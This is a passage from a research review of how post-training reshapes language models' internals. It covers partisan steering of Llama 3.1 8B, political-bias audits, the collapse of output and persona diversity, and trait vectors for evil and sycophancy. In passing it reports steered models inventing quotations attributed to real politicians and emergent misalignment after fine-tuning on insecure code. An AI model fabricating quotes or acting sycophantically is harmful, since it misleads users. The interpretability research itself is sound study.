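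All five latents were inactive on all 84 prompts in the post-trained model. Tam stresses that they were at zero and not merely weaker, but the autoencoder can't distinguish the two, because it records a latent that drops from 60th to 70th place in strength as zero even if it has barely weakened. The latents were also rarely active in the base model. The anti-Biden latent was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt. The latent for abortion and guns was active on six prompts, but three of these were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

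The wider change in the latents is clearer. Each model had 64 active latents on each of 84 prompts, for a total of 5,376 activations. These involved 706 different latents in the base model and 244 in the post-trained model. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active latents. Since the dictionary came from tweets, it may also lack latents for much of what a chatbot represents when it begins an answer.

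These results differ from pure disconnection, in which the scores would keep their spread but stop affecting the output. If the scores are compressed and the policy latents are mostly inactive, neutral text is unsurprising even if later layers use partisan information exactly as before. Evidence that post-training also changed how later layers use that information has to come from steering.

### Why neutral text scores as Republican

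The post-trained model's mean score of 0.169 is higher than that of the average Republican tweet, although Tam judged its text to be balanced on every prompt. To explain this offset, Tam used the autoencoder to split the score into three parts:

w · h = w · b + Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · ε

Here b is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, z_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is its direction, and ε is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. On average, the constant contributed 0.114 (68%), the latents 0.041 (24%) and the error 0.013 (8%).

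The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect the model's opinion about any particular one. Tam interprets it as the position of the average congressional tweet on the partisan axis. But the constant is 0.114, and any average of the tweets would fall between the Democratic mean of −0.086 and the Republican mean of 0.080. The constant probably differs from that average because the active latents also contribute to each tweet's score. Tam's broader point still holds, since most of the offset is a property of the autoencoder and not of the individual prompts.

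On a typical prompt, about 34 latents added 0.232 in the Republican direction and about 30 added 0.191 in the Democratic direction, so their net contribution was small. One latent accounted for 79% of that net contribution. It was active on tweets with numbered items, lettered points and cited statistics, on subjects from fentanyl to election reform. Of the 20 tweets that Tam sorted by party, 18 were Republican. The post-trained model also tends to write in lists, and it seems to score as slightly Republican because more of the formal, itemized tweets came from Republicans.

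Confusing style with politics could also affect the compression. When a model answers nearly every question with a structured overview, a direction learned from tweets will give its answers similar scores, even if the model represents the politics of each subject as distinctly as it did before post-training.

### Steering with single latents

In the steering test, Tam added the direction of one latent at a time to the layer 18 activations of both models as they generated text, scaling it to a length of up to 6. Tam tested two political latents and three style latents, with the full partisan direction as a control. The six directions, five strengths and 12 prompts gave 360 texts per model.

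The political latents shaped the base model's completions. In a sentence about diversity programs in the federal government, the anti-Biden latent made the model call them "a joke", and the latent for progressive legislation made it call them a moral imperative. With either latent, the post-trained model described what the programs were designed to do. On the abortion prompt, the progressive latent led the base model to criticize a ban on federal funding, while the post-trained model wrote that the issue was complex and debated.

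Tam concludes that post-training severs the causal path from the partisan directions to the text, but leaves the representation itself responsive, because steering moved the partisan score equally in both models. This equality follows from arithmetic, however. Adding αd to any activation changes its score by

w · (h + αd) − w · h = α (w · d)

which doesn't depend on h or on the model. To learn whether the post-trained model still processes the push, Tam would have to measure its effect in later layers.

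The difference between the texts is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the influence has fallen to zero. Suppose a model can open its answer in a partisan or a balanced way, and the log-odds of the partisan opening are 0 in the base model and −6 in the post-trained model. If the same push adds 3 to the log-odds in both, the probability of a partisan opening rises from 50% to 95% in the base model, but only from 0.2% to 5% in the post-trained model. Someone reading a dozen answers would probably see a change only in the base model, even though the causal effect on the log-odds is the same. Measuring the probabilities of the two openings would distinguish this case from one in which the push has no effect on the answers.

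Tam's examples also show the latents slightly influencing the post-trained model's answers. When pushed with the anti-Biden latent, the model wrote that diversity programs create a workplace that respects all employees, while with the progressive latent it wrote that they address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalized groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing. One would expect this if post-training had fixed the style of answer but the push still had some effect within that style.

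### Severed or weakened

Steering along the whole partisan direction does change the post-trained model's text. For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the model's layer 18 activations by 15% to 30% of their length on 150 prompts. When pushed to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable, and when pushed to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians, usually from the party that matched the push. Steering did not affect its answers to prompts about cars and home energy.

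The pushes didn't always have the expected effect. Pushing the model left or right led it to oppose repealing Obamacare, and a push to the left led it to criticize enlarging the Supreme Court and attribute that criticism to Barack Obama. Removing the partisan component didn't guarantee neutrality either, as the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. The direction evidently influences the text but doesn't fully control its political stance.

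Tam cites these experiments in *The Neutral Mask* as proof that the neutrality is fragile. They are also evidence against the claim that post-training severed the path, since an intervention at the same layer of the same model changed the output. A weakened path fits both sets of results better than a severed one. Single latents also capture only a small part of the partisan direction, since a push along the anti-Biden latent moved the score about an eighth as far as a push of the same nominal strength along the full direction.

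Prompt format could also explain the conflicting results. In the earlier experiments, the post-trained model continued sentences as a web page might, in one case adding a syndicated columnist's byline, so the prompts were probably plain text. The later replies read like a chatbot's. The partisan direction may therefore have a strong effect when the network continues a document and a weak one when it answers as the Assistant. The selection view also predicts this difference, because partisan voices would still be available to the network but would belong to speakers other than the Assistant.

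However, the chat format alone doesn't block the influence. Kim and colleagues gave the models they steered a chat prompt and the beginning of an answer, which included the words "I believe that". This left little room for a balanced introduction, and steering changed the stance of the essays.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered the same post-trained Llama that Tam studied. They asked it to agree or disagree with the statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They computed directions from the mean activations on liberal and conservative texts and added them to a quarter of the model's attention heads. The answers shifted as intended under all 11 wordings of the question. Directions from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian,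 Slovenian and French, although irrelevant answers and refusals often became more frequent in these languages.

Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect without direct edits to the activations. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B a one-line system prompt telling it to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They recorded its activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, such as liberal and conservative or good and bad. Without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). Under the liberal prompt, words on the liberal side also tended to be on the good side (r = 0.75). Under the conservative prompt, the correlation was about as strong but reversed.

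This geometry also predicted the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis and asked it to place words on another. For instance, they steered from hard towards soft and asked whether a word was good or bad. When two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal prompt than under the conservative one, steering along one also tended to change answers about the other more under the liberal prompt. Across 1,056 combinations of axes, the difference in alignment between the two prompts correlated with the difference in steering effect at 0.69.

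The near-zero correlation without a prompt suggests another possible explanation for neutral answers. The default Assistant may distinguish liberal words from conservative ones without representing either side as better. Political concepts would then still influence its output, but in their usual context they wouldn't favour a side. Kozlowski and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the base model represents one side as better by default.

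Post-training also does not always weaken the influence of an inherited representation. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading cues about which answer to give. They have only a weak trace of the relevant direction, which post-training amplifies three- to fivefold and causes to influence the answers. The latent for Chinese Communist Party positions that crosscoders found in Qwen also strongly affected that post-trained model's text.

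The evidence supports a limited form of the disconnection view. In one model, with open-ended prompts, two political latents had much less visible influence on the text after post-training. A stronger test would give the base and post-trained versions the same prompts in the same format, find a partisan direction in each, steer along it in proportion to the length of the activations, and have raters score the texts without knowing which version wrote them. It would also include other models, because Tam examined only the Llama 3.1 family and developers can train models to be partisan as well as neutral.

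### Does the left lean come from forced choices?

Tam's finding of neutrality seems to contradict many audits that place language models on the left. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 26 models in which 96.3% of the results fell in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant. Tam attributes such results to the format of the questions. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. A model that would normally present both sides has to choose one, and its choices may happen to match what the test counts as left-wing.

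There is good evidence that the format of a question affects a model's answer. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, review studies in which changing "agree or disagree" to "disagree or agree" could alter the response. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models also adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking.

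*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire on general political positions with their votes on actual referendums. On the questionnaire, models agreed most with parties on the left and less with each party further to the right. On the referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which shows an aversion to change that an abstract questionnaire would miss.

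Bućan and colleagues measured how far instructions can move forced-choice answers. They gave seven leading models 12 ideological personas, such as a hardline social authoritarian, and collected 63,700 answers. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while differences between the models explained less than 3%. The personas' share is large partly because the researchers chose them to span the political spectrum. Still, a single position on the political compass describes only how a model answers under one set of instructions. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that explicitly right-authoritarian personas moved all seven open models they tested in the intended direction, whereas left-libertarian ones had mixed effects on the smaller models.

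But format doesn't explain the whole lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* points out that agreeing moves a respondent to the right on more Political Compass statements than it moves them to the left. A model that agreed with everything would therefore score right, yet models score clearly left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a multiple-choice design in which habits such as always picking the same option would cancel out and place a model near the centre. The larger post-trained models still landed mostly in the libertarian-left quadrant.

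Open-ended writing also shows a political lean. *IssueBench* (2025) uses 2.49 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues, and Lerner and Yvon summarize its result as a close alignment with US Democrats. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites one study in which people perceived a leftward slant in models' responses, and another that found generated text to be more similar to the language of Democratic members of Congress. The unsteered essays Kim and colleagues collected were on the liberal side of the scale for all three models. But their prompts asked for a belief, which put some of the same pressure on the models to take a side as a questionnaire does.

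The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B is not always neutral. When Kozlowski and colleagues gave it controversial statements without a system prompt, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Tam's unfinished sentences may have produced balanced text partly because the model is more likely to respond to an unfinished sentence with an overview of the subject, and to a claim with a verdict. *The Neutral Mask* therefore shows that this model can withhold a stance, but not that it lacks one.

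Models can also take sides when they are allowed to stay neutral. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed nine models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. The models answered multiple-choice questions about each post, with "neutral" and "not sure" among the options, and also wrote replies and comments. Most of them tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose posts from Russia's ruling party, although this is not a left–right division. The prompts asked the models to state their own stance, and the researchers had selected controversial posts.

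It is harder to establish whether the lean comes from pretraining or post-training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the lean follows from the aims of post-training. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a survey in which base models leaned conservative and post-trained ones shifted left. But Lerner and Yvon cite later work that found such surveys unusable for base models, because the models' answers depended too much on the wording.

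Lerner and Yvon avoid questionnaires by measuring how well models predict texts from different parties. For a text t of L tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(t) = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L)

so a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. Across five pairs of base and post-trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions' perplexities for the parties correlated at up to 0.99. In a related ranking of party manifestos from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would give every group 2, social democrats scored 3.0 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Nationalist and radical right parties scored 0.7 in the base model and 0.8 in the post-trained one.

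A text can be predictable without the model agreeing with it, and parties also differ in style and in how often their texts appear online. But perplexity is calculated directly from the model's output probabilities, so the difference between parties is present in the output. Post-training left this inherited difference almost unchanged, even though it taught the same Llama model to answer many political prompts with a list of arguments for and against.

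## The view that post-training narrows the range of characters

On the narrowing view, post-training leaves a model with a smaller range of characters than it had before. This may refer to the answers the model gives by default, the characters it can enact when asked, or the space in which it represents them. For example, a model that answers nearly every political question with a list of arguments has become more uniform in its answers, regardless of what it still represents about politics.

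These can change independently, as the four characters from the earlier toy example show. Suppose that the base model, given no instructions, writes as the drill sergeant, the tax inspector, the teacher and the nurse equally often, while the post-trained model writes as the nurse 97% of the time and as each of the others 1% of the time. One way to count the characters in use is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each character's share. This gives 4 for the base model and about 1.2 for the post-trained one. Yet the post-trained model may still play a convincing drill sergeant on request, and its warmth scores may still run from −2 to 2. Conversely, the scores could shrink to a tenth of their former spread without making the replies less varied, if a later layer multiplied them by ten.

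### Less varied answers by default

The evidence is strongest for default answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety across 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics and programming to stories and contested questions. They then used a separate network to convert each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between these vectors.

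The versions are one base model and three lineages trained from it. The Think model reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
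|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, the 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers in the base model and about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. The vocabulary did not shrink in the same way, so the models often expressed the same content in different words.

Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain why they lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, since two reasoning models wrote the answers for Think's SFT, whereas Instruct's came from a wider set of sources. SFT on Think's data reduced diversity, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity and recovered a median of 40% of that loss.

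However, the two datasets differ in more than the number of sources. Instruct's data also leave out the reasoning and add examples of calling software functions. The small effect of DPO on Think may mean that little diversity remained to remove. Both lineages ended at nearly the same level of diversity, from which Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls but not its final level. The RL-Zero models avoided most of the loss, but they also learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, and a language model that compared their stories with the base model's chose theirs only about half the time.

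Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. For instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and for one set of programming tasks, less than 10% did.

On contested questions, which have no answer key, the Think model lost 78% of its diversity. But according to a classifier that detects contradictions between answers, Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Answers can evidently be similar in subject and wording and still take opposite sides. The contradictions might reflect several points of view or mere incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which viewpoints, if any, disappeared.

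Stories bear more directly on character. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues had models continue the words "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. They measured diversity as the average entropy of these labels, which is zero if every story gets the same labels.

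In a comparison of eight base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with their post-trained versions, larger base models told more varied stories, while larger post-trained models generally told less varied ones, so the gap widened with size. Asking a post-trained model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, made its stories more varied but did not close the gap.

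A further experiment isolates the role of the data better than the OLMo comparison does. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories that differed only in the number of topics (5, 14 or 48). After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied stories produced more varied output. The same held when the researchers restricted the personas in the stories.

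Springer and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the drop in diversity. They pretrained models on documents interspersed with short tags for topic, setting and similar features. During SFT, they excluded the tags from the loss, so that training changed how the model responds to a tag without directly changing which tags it chooses. After training, the model writes its own tags before writing the story. At 2.5 billion parameters, the diversity score was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with this method. The model trained with this method scored only 7.01 when it skipped the tags.

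The same weights could produce either nearly as much variety as the base model or little more than a model with ordinary SFT. By default, these models' answers were much less varied than what they could write. The gap might be smaller in ordinary assistants, because the method depended on the unusual pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model, using the tags only in SFT gave 7.06, not far above the 6.64 from ordinary SFT.

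### Characters on request

Developers want an assistant to have a consistent default character, so they may have intended the fall in default variety. Losing the ability to play other characters when a user asks would be more serious. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to show this loss.

They gave models personas of increasing detail. The simplest specified only age and gender, and the most detailed added education, decision style and background. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the final-layer activations over the answers to obtain one vector v per persona, and then calculated the mean distance |v_i − v_j| between personas at each level of detail. They call the fall in this distance from the simplest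 to the most detailed personas "persona manifold collapse":

collapse = 1 − (mean distance, detailed personas) / (mean distance, simple personas)

With more detail, the distances between characters shrank in every model, and by a larger percentage in the post-trained ones.

| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
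| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the collapse. But with all five attributes, the personas are about as far apart in the post-trained models as in the base models, and slightly farther in two of the three pairs. The percentages differ mainly because the post-trained models start with simple personas that are much farther apart. A base model may often ignore an instruction to answer as a young woman, which would keep its simple personas close together. In that case, the larger collapse partly reflects that post-training taught the models to follow such instructions.

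Distances also depend on the typical length of each model's activations. The two Qwen-72B models may differ in more than post-training, because only the post-trained model's name indicates that it handles images. So the rise from 35% to 59% doesn't show that the post-trained model has fewer characters available.

A behavioural test in the same study fits the narrowing view somewhat better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected pairs of social groups that disagree strongly in surveys and checked whether disagreement between the models' versions of these groups correlated with the survey disagreement. On political opinions, the correlation fell from 0.14 in the base Qwen-72B to −0.12 in the post-trained version. On moral dilemmas, it fell from −0.07 to −0.29. It also fell on both tests for Qwen3-8B but hardly changed for Llama. However, the base models did poorly too, with a best result of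 0.30, and choosing only pairs with strong disagreement tends to lower any correlation.

These tests compare group averages. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated individuals vary as people do. The researchers built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as country, social class and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

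They treated each set of answers as a point in a space of 44 dimensions and drew a sphere around each person's point, reaching as far as one of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated persona, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the models. They also estimated the local dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby points differ. It was 14.4 for the human answers and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the models. The eighth, a role-play model from the company MiniMax, reached 22.3 but had a coverage of only 0.06, so its answers were varied but mostly unlike those of real people.

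The other models often followed their instructions too strictly. In Qwen3-32B, personas described as high on a trait scored on average 13.7 standard deviations above those described as low. Psychologists already call a difference of 2 huge. The study design explains part of this contrast, because nobody had told the human respondents to be high or low on any trait. Still, the result suggests caricature more than an inability to tell characters apart.

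Training a model specifically for role-play narrowed its questionnaire answers further. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on characters from literature. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the fine-tuned model chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. The researchers measured the number of options in use as 1/Σp², where p is each option's share of the answers. The fine-tuned model scored 1.36 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for people. But on a set of 131 moral scenarios, the same model scored 4.27, the highest of the eight models. So a model that looks narrow on one questionnaire may vary widely on another task.

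Xiao and colleagues didn't test base models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the narrowness comes from post-training. They explain that base models don't reliably follow a persona instruction, and that it would be hard to tell a model that fails to play any role at all from one that can play only a narrow range of roles. The comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues has the same problem.

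### The effective dimension of persona space

Characters could also lose variety inside the model. If a researcher records one activation per character, the resulting points vary a great deal along some directions and little along others. Principal component analysis gives the variance λ along each direction. The effective dimension is the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the total, and a common measure of it is the participation ratio:

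PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Xiao and colleagues use the same formula to count answer options, but here it applies to shares of variance. Four directions with equal variances give 4. Variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 100/30, or 3.3, and variances of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 100/81.38, or 1.2. In the last case, the characters differ almost entirely along one direction, such as from cold to warm, and the model has little capacity to represent someone who is warm but strict.

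The participation ratio and the distance between characters measure different kinds of narrowing, so a complete account needs both. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen characters is twice the sum of the variances. Both sets of four variances add up to 10, so this average is 20 for each, even though the participation ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.2. If every variance instead shrank to a hundredth of its value, all distances would fall to a tenth of theirs and the participation ratio would stay the same.

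Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured the effective dimension before and after harmful fine-tuning. They prompted Qwen3-235B with 1,000 short persona descriptions, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token in all 94 layers. They repeated this with a version fine-tuned on insecure code to induce emergent misalignment, and with a control version fine-tuned on secure code.

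In the last layer, the participation ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two versions was only 0.52 points. Costa and Vicente infer that the model had become worse at distinguishing characters, and its questionnaire answers in character had also become more extreme and less repeatable. But the internal effect is small outside the final layers. Activations in the final layers largely determine the next token, so the effect may partly reflect more similar predictions about how to begin the reply. Each condition also had only one training run.

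Costa and Vicente use "base" for the model before their own fine-tuning, which had already gone through normal post-training. Their result shows that further training can reduce the effective dimension of persona space in the last layer, but not whether turning a base model into an assistant does the same.

Even without harmful training, a small set of persona directions can overlap considerably. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively spans, for sets of eight persona vectors in several reasoning models and one ordinary assistant. The values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. The corresponding base models were not measured, so the overlap could already have been present after pretraining.

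### From narrow answers to a narrow space

The closest stage-by-stage measurement of internal dimension covers texts in general. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed a Llama-based model of eight billion parameters through the Tülu 3.1 post-training stages. It used the last-layer activations at the final token of each text to calculate an effective rank, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is now each direction's share of the variance. The effective rank is 3.6 for the variances 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 1.5 for 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it usually behaves much like the participation ratio.

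The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. In OLMo 3, answers lost most of their variety during SFT and DPO. The two studies used different models and texts, but Springer and colleagues provide a closer link, since they used the Tülu 3 dataset for SFT and found that stories became less diverse. This kind of training can apparently make answers more uniform while spreading activations over more directions. But the added directions may have nothing to do with character. They could encode instructions and formats while the part of the space that distinguishes characters contracts.

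The weights show no sign of a general loss of dimension. *GRRR* (2026) compared models' weight matrices before and after SFT and reinforcement learning and found that their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, were almost unchanged. Post-training mainly redistributed the effect among directions. But the activations that reach a matrix can occupy less of the space even if its singular values stay the same, so this result rules out only a crude form of narrowing, in which the weights themselves lose dimensions.

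In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied both the answers and the activations of models giving advice. They sorted replies to people's problems into five styles, based on how comforting and how constructive the replies were. On 1,652 problems, the base OLMo-3-7B gave a supportive, reassuring reply 26.9% of the time. This share rose to 70.2% after SFT and 74.0% in the final Instruct model.

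Kumar and colleagues then trained a probe on the Instruct model's activations just before each reply began, to predict whether a human adviser had chosen to comfort, challenge or give practical help. They counted unconstructive replies as their constructive counterparts. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the three approaches, was 65.4%, while the model's replies matched the human approach only 30.8% of the time. Where the human adviser had challenged the person, the probe was right in 75% of cases, but the model offered a constructive challenge in only 5%.

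This shows that a model can give uniform replies even when it has information that would support different ones. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps a range of characters. A probe that used only the vectors for the words in the prompt, before any layer had processed them, already reached 59.9%, so most of the information was available from the wording. The probe also had to choose among only three options, whereas a reply could fail in other ways, such as being harsh without being constructive. Asking for another approach also helped only partly. When Kumar and colleagues gave the model guidance derived from the human reply, the share of problems for which at least one of six attempts challenged the person constructively roughly tripled from 7.9% but stayed below 25%.

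Narrower output therefore doesn't imply a narrower internal space. It could still lead to one, because a model that never has to distinguish a pirate from a prophet may eventually stop representing the difference. Activations recorded on default answers can't show whether this has happened, since similar texts produce similar activations in almost any network. The drop in active latents on political prompts in Llama 3.1 8B is ambiguous for this reason. The persona components of base and post-trained Gemma 2 27B are nearly identical, but both sets were computed only from the post-trained model's texts.

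The missing measurement is the participation ratio of persona activations in a base model and its post-trained version, along with their total variance relative to typical activation length. Both models would have to write as the same large set of characters in a format that a base model can follow, such as the descriptions of Alex that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. Researchers would need to discard failed portrayals, or a base model that doesn't follow its instructions would look narrow. They would also need to run each model on the other's texts to separate a change in the network from a change in what it writes. They could repeat this with OLMo 3 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. If the default answers became more uniform while both measures stayed level, post-training would have changed which character the model plays by default and left the space of characters largely intact.

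## Whether trait directions survive post-training, and which stage changes them

Moskvoretskii and colleagues have already compared individual traits stage by stage. They extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3-7B and used them to steer the base model and its versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. If the selection view is right, the base model's vectors should keep working after post-training.

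### Four traits traced through pretraining

For each of the four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), the researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of opposing descriptions of Alex. In one pair for evil, Alex wants others to suffer in one description and wants to keep them safe in the other. The model then continues a sentence about what Alex does with, for example, a neighbour's lost wallet. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers used these scores to filter the continuations.

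The vectors added to steer the base checkpoints were half as long as a typical activation for three of the traits and 0.3 times as long for humour, so the steering was strong. The steering effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it, over 20 new prompts with ten continuations each.

After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo's continuations were still incoherent. After 12.6 billion, or about 0.22% of pretraining, the researchers could extract working vectors for every trait except humour. At 21 billion tokens, the evil vector turned a bland sentence about business competitors into "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The directions may form earlier, since the method can't find them until the model can write coherently in character.

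As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length, and with vectors computed after randomly reassigning the continuations to the two groups. Both controls had effects near zero at the five checkpoints they tested, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

The table shows how well the vectors carried over to the final post-trained model, in points on the 100-point scale. The earliest humorous vector comes from 21 billion tokens and the other three from 12.6 billion.

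| Trait | Earliest vector in its own checkpoint | Earliest vector in the post-trained model | Last base vector in the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +9.7 | +0.1 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +16.9 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits the trait directions instead of rebuilding them. The vectors from the end of pretraining support this for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, but the earliest vectors support it only for sycophancy. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but the rise is 0.09 points on a scale of 100, which is too small to matter in practice. For impoliteness, no vector from the first trillion tokens had a significant effect on the post-trained model.

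The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had working vectors for evil and impoliteness. Vectors from the last base checkpoint again steered the post-trained model, raising sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. The earliest sycophancy vector added 16.1 points in the final base model but only 3.5 in the post-trained one, which was not significant. It therefore lost much of its influence during post-training, whereas OLMo's earliest sycophancy vector kept about two-thirds of the last base vector's effect.

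### What makes two directions the same

In OLMo, the earliest vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in OLMo's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4096), so the early and late vectors are clearly related, but they are still about 73 degrees apart.

A vector that is mostly off-target can still steer a model if the off-target part doesn't affect later layers. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the reply depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.32. If both are scaled to the same length, as in the OLMo experiments, the off-target vector has 32% of the other's effect. Increasing the steering strength can make up the difference until the second number begins to disrupt something else, such as the coherence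 of the text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can't reveal which of several vectors a model uses. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The paper also compares vectors from two extraction methods in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts received similar trait scores. This experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that both have little effect would also produce similar scores. That seems a real possibility when their cosine is as low as −0.54.

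The late vector, like the early one, may only approximate the direction the model uses. If each has a cosine of 0.55 with that direction and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.55², or about 0.30, yet both would steer equally well.

The measured effects don't follow the cosines closely. On the post-trained model, the earliest vectors have about 1% of the late vectors' effect for evil and 66% for sycophancy, while the overlap alone would predict about 30%. One reason may be that, as with political steering, a model with a strong default answer hardly changes it until the steering is large.

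The vectors may also represent different versions of a trait. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, all using the same final base model. The vectors' pairwise cosines were below 0.5, but each vector also worked on the other formats. For instance, the description vector raised the evil score in dialogues by 21.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. Replacing the language model that scored the texts hardly changed the vectors (cosines of at least 0.93), so noise in the scoring can't explain the low cosines. However, steering with the description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal. Similarly, sadism became more common in the evil continuations as pretraining went on.

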